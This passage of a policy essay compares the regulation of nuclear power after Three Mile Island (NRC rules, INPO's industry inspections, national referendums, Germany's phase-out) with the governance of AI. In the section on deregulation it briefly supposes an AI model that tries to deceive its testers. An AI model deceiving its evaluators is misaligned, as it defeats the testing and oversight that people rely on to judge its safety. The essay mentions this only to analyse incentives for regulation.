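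The causes of the 71 cancellations from 1979 onwards are less clear. Demand forecasts kept falling, but the accident also led to stricter rules, which raised costs. Nobody knows whether utilities would have started ordering again in the 1980s without the accident. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, called nuclear power an option "that no electric utility would seriously consider". Five years later GAO, Congress's auditor, named higher costs and strong public opposition as obstacles. No company began building another reactor in the United States until 2013, and the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* attributes this largely to cheaper gas and the construction delays of earlier decades.

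### What changed after Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident began when a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misunderstood what their instruments showed and cut back the emergency cooling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, says in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the small release of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

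President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* called for strict federal standards, but warned that "merely meeting the requirements of a government regulation does not guarantee safety". The commission wanted the industry to set and enforce higher standards of its own. It also proposed replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, which never happened.

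The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for ten months and began to require approved evacuation plans. It now keeps at least two inspectors at every plant and requires immediate notice of serious events, according to its *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance*. It also enforced its rules more strictly. In the late 1980s, closer monitoring led to multi-year shutdowns at plants the agency considered unsafe, according to *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996).

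None of this closed the industry. The number of operable reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, as utilities finished plants they had ordered before the accident.

### The industry's own inspectors

In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. They thought another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," the head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) explains how INPO works, drawing heavily on a study by the political scientist Joseph Rees.

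INPO's teams examine a plant's equipment, procedures, staff and management. They had carried out more than 1,200 of these reviews by 2010. Once a year the chief executives meet in private and INPO's president shows them how every company scored, a practice one executive called "management by embarrassment". The best performers get praise and a plaque, while those at the bottom have to discuss their problems in front of their peers.

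INPO at first sent its reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame the worst plants. But chief executives worried about what the reports might reveal, and inspectors wrote so tactfully that the criticism became hard to find. INPO then began giving each report only to the plant's owner, and James Ellis, who later became INPO's chief executive, said discussions became more candid. AI audits may therefore be hard to make both public and blunt. Auditors in Illinois, whose reports will be public, may choose their words as carefully as INPO's inspectors did.

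At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO repeatedly found that managers were not enforcing standards, and the company did little about it. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then assembled a panel of industry executives, whose harsh criticism led the company's board to push its top managers into early retirement. The new managers made the changes INPO wanted. Taylor and Wolak present this as proof that INPO can hold a company to its recommendations, but the company made the changes only after the NRC had shut the plant down.

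INPO is a partial exception to Culpepper's theory that business uses obscure technical decisions to get weaker rules. The utilities made such decisions in private, but used them to demand more of one another, because an accident at one utility would have hurt the others.

### Did the reactors become safer?

Serious accidents are so rare that researchers mostly count smaller failures. The industry's trade association claimed that automatic emergency shutdowns fell by almost 90 percent between 1980 and 1995, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996). Taylor and Wolak report that David and colleagues estimated a drop in a running reactor's chance of an unplanned outage after the accident, with the largest drop at the plants that had been least reliable. This pattern would fit inspectors concentrating on the worst plants, but plants with unusually bad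 records also tend to improve without help.

Another common measure is the capacity factor, the electricity a reactor produces as a share of what it could produce by running at full power all year. The trade magazine Nuclear News credits INPO with spurring a very rapid improvement. But according to the Energy Information Administration, the average was 64.5 percent in 1978, fell to 54.4 percent in 1983 and did not pass its 1978 level until 1990. It reached 88 percent only in 2000. A plant produces nothing while its owner installs new safety equipment, so the early fall is not evidence that reactors had become more dangerous. The slow recovery suggests that INPO was not the only cause of the later gains.

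Taylor and Wolak list several others. A few experienced companies bought many plants or took over running them, and some states began paying owners more for keeping their reactors running. About half of American reactors also passed from utilities with government-controlled prices to companies that sold power on the open market.

Some policymakers feared that these new owners would neglect safety for profit. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that had been sold with those that had not, and found that safety improved after the sales. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in this kind of research and found much smaller and less certain effects. Even their estimates show little sign that the sales made reactors less safe. A reactor earns nothing during an unexpected shutdown, so its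 owner makes money by preventing many of the faults that could also lead to an accident, whereas an AI company can keep selling a model that tries to deceive its testers.

The NRC's new rules and INPO's inspections began within months of each other and covered every plant in the country, so no comparison can show how much each achieved. Together they very probably made reactors safer.

### Five votes on nuclear power

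| Vote | Result | Legal force | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, June 1976 | 67% rejected strict limits on reactors | Binding | Milder limits, passed days earlier, stopped new reactors |
| Austria, November 1978 | 50.5% voted against opening a finished reactor | Binding | The reactor never opened |
| Sweden, March 1980 | 58% chose a slow phase-out, 39% a fast one | Advisory | Six of twelve reactors still run |
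| Italy, November 1987 | 72–81% voted to repeal three laws | Binding | All reactors had closed by 1990 |
| Italy, June 2011 | 94% voted to repeal plans for new reactors | Binding if most voters took part | The government dropped its plans |

California's Proposition 15 would have cut the output of existing reactors unless their owners accepted full liability for accidents and two-thirds of the legislature approved their safety systems and waste plans. Five days before the vote, Governor Jerry Brown signed laws that barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of nuclear waste permanently. These laws gave uneasy voters a less drastic alternative, and the initiative lost by two to one.

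The federal government still has no permanent storage site for the waste, so the temporary limit has lasted fifty years. The Energy Information Administration links four cancelled reactors to the limit, but companies finished the Californian reactors they were already building. Although campaigners lost the vote, they probably brought about the law, because legislators wanted to prevent something stricter.

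The law also survived a challenge in the Supreme Court in 1983. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of reactors, but California had justified its law by citing the cost of building plants with no way to dispose of their waste. If Congress reserved the regulation of AI safety for the federal government, states might have to defend their AI laws on similar grounds.

Austria's vote was the most decisive. Referendums on bills are binding under its constitution, and this bill concerned a single finished reactor at Zwentendorf. Voters rejected the reactor by fewer than 30,000 votes. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some conservatives who supported nuclear power probably voted against the reactor to remove him. He stayed in office and won a larger majority in an election six months later. Before that election, Parliament unanimously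 banned nuclear power. Austria had plenty of hydropower and no running reactors to replace, so the ban cost little beyond the money already spent on Zwentendorf.

In Sweden's referendum, voters could choose only how to phase out nuclear power. The two slower options, which together won 58 percent, allowed the industry to finish its twelve planned reactors and made closing them later depend on jobs and electricity supply. Parliament set a deadline of 2010, then dropped it in 1997. The government forced two reactors to close, in 1999 and 2005, and owners shut four more between 2015 and 2020, mostly because the reactors were losing money. Lindblom would have expected politicians to abandon a promise with such conditions once the economy depended on the reactors.

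Italians can use a referendum to repeal a law but not to write one. In 1987, a year and a half after the explosion at the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine, they voted on narrow questions, such as whether the state could impose a plant on an unwilling town. None of the questions required a reactor to close, but politicians took the result as a rejection of nuclear power and closed them all. In 2011 Silvio Berlusconi's government tried to revive the industry, but voters rejected its plans three months after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. Turnout was about 55 percent, above the 50 percent needed to make the result valid.

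American voters have also closed a working reactor. Rancho Seco belonged to Sacramento's public utility, which had an elected board, so closing it did not require persuading a private owner or a legislature. In 1989, 53 percent of voters chose to shut the plant, which was expensive and unreliable, and the utility did so the next day.

### Germany's exit and other countries' reversals

Germany gave up nuclear power without a national referendum. The Green party, which grew partly out of protests against reactors, joined the government in 1998 and agreed a gradual phase-out with the utilities two years later. In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel extended the reactors' lives by 12 years on average. The Fukushima disaster happened six months later. Merkel then shut eight of Germany's 17 reactors, and parliament voted by a large majority to close the rest by the end of 2022. About two weeks after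 the disaster, the Greens won control of the government in Baden-Württemberg, a rich state that Merkel's party had led for decades.

Germany's last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because Russia had cut gas supplies. The decision to phase out nuclear power lasted partly because one party still cared about the issue after most voters had lost interest. The utilities also stopped investing in their plants once they expected to close them, and demolition now makes the exit hard to reverse. In 2021, the government agreed to pay the companies about €2.4 billion in compensation.

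Other countries have changed course. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and Italy's government approved a draft law that year to bring nuclear power back. Sweden's government now wants new reactors. In Taiwan, 74 percent of those who voted in August 2025 wanted to restart a closed plant if regulators found it safe. The referendum still failed, because the law also required a quarter of all eligible voters to vote yes.

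### Stopping reactors or making them safer

Austria's vote removed the risk of a meltdown at the reactor it kept from opening, but people still needed electricity. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha found in 2022 that Germany had replaced its lost nuclear power mainly with coal and imports. This removed a small risk of a terrible accident but caused a steady number of less noticeable deaths from dirtier air, which made up most of the estimated cost.

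The main American safety improvements came from people who accepted that the reactors would keep running. The Kemeny Commission, the NRC and INPO dealt with training, control rooms and management. The referendum campaigns were mostly about whether a plant should exist, and operators can't learn from a yes or no vote on that how to run the plant.

Opponents may still have improved safety by slowing construction. *Uranium Triangle* finds that reactors with longer licence reviews later had fewer reportable safety events, even after adjusting for many other differences. Perhaps reviewers used the extra time to find faults. But the reactors they examined longest may also have differed in ways the data do not capture, so this is only suggestive evidence for slowing AI development. It would support a delay in which somebody examines the model, but not one caused by a shortage of chips.

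### How far the comparison holds for AI

The Zwentendorf reactor could not be moved out of Austria, but an AI company can copy a finished model to a data centre in another country within hours and train the next one wherever the rules are looser. Austria was also not fully protected from nuclear accidents, because a Czech nuclear plant later opened about 50 kilometres from its border. A dangerous AI model could do harm from much further away. Data centres, like reactors, are fixed in place, so local votes have been able to stop them.

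Speed also makes AI harder to control. An American reactor could take up to 15 years to complete, according to GAO, and its owner needed federal permission to build it and again to run it. Opponents had years to organise, and the NRC could keep finished reactors from operating after the accident. AI companies often release several models in a year and need no American licence for any of them. After the Hugging Face attack, no federal agency could halt new releases for ten months while it wrote better rules, as the NRC could with reactors.

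INPO's methods would be easier to copy than a licensing system. The six companies that signed the White House Accord already meet regularly, and could agree to let a common body inspect and rank them. But most utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor. Regulators also set their prices, so utilities had little to gain from taking extra risks. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a method for monitoring a model may reveal how the company built it.

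The utilities also believed that one more accident could shut them all down, since coal and gas could replace nuclear power. Taylor and Wolak argue that banks had no such fear before 2008, because governments considered finance essential. AI companies may be in the banks' position if officials think the country needs AI for economic growth or to compete with China. No government responded to the Hugging Face attack by shutting down OpenAI, let alone its competitors. A company has less reason to inspect a competitor if it expects to stay open after that competitor has an accident.
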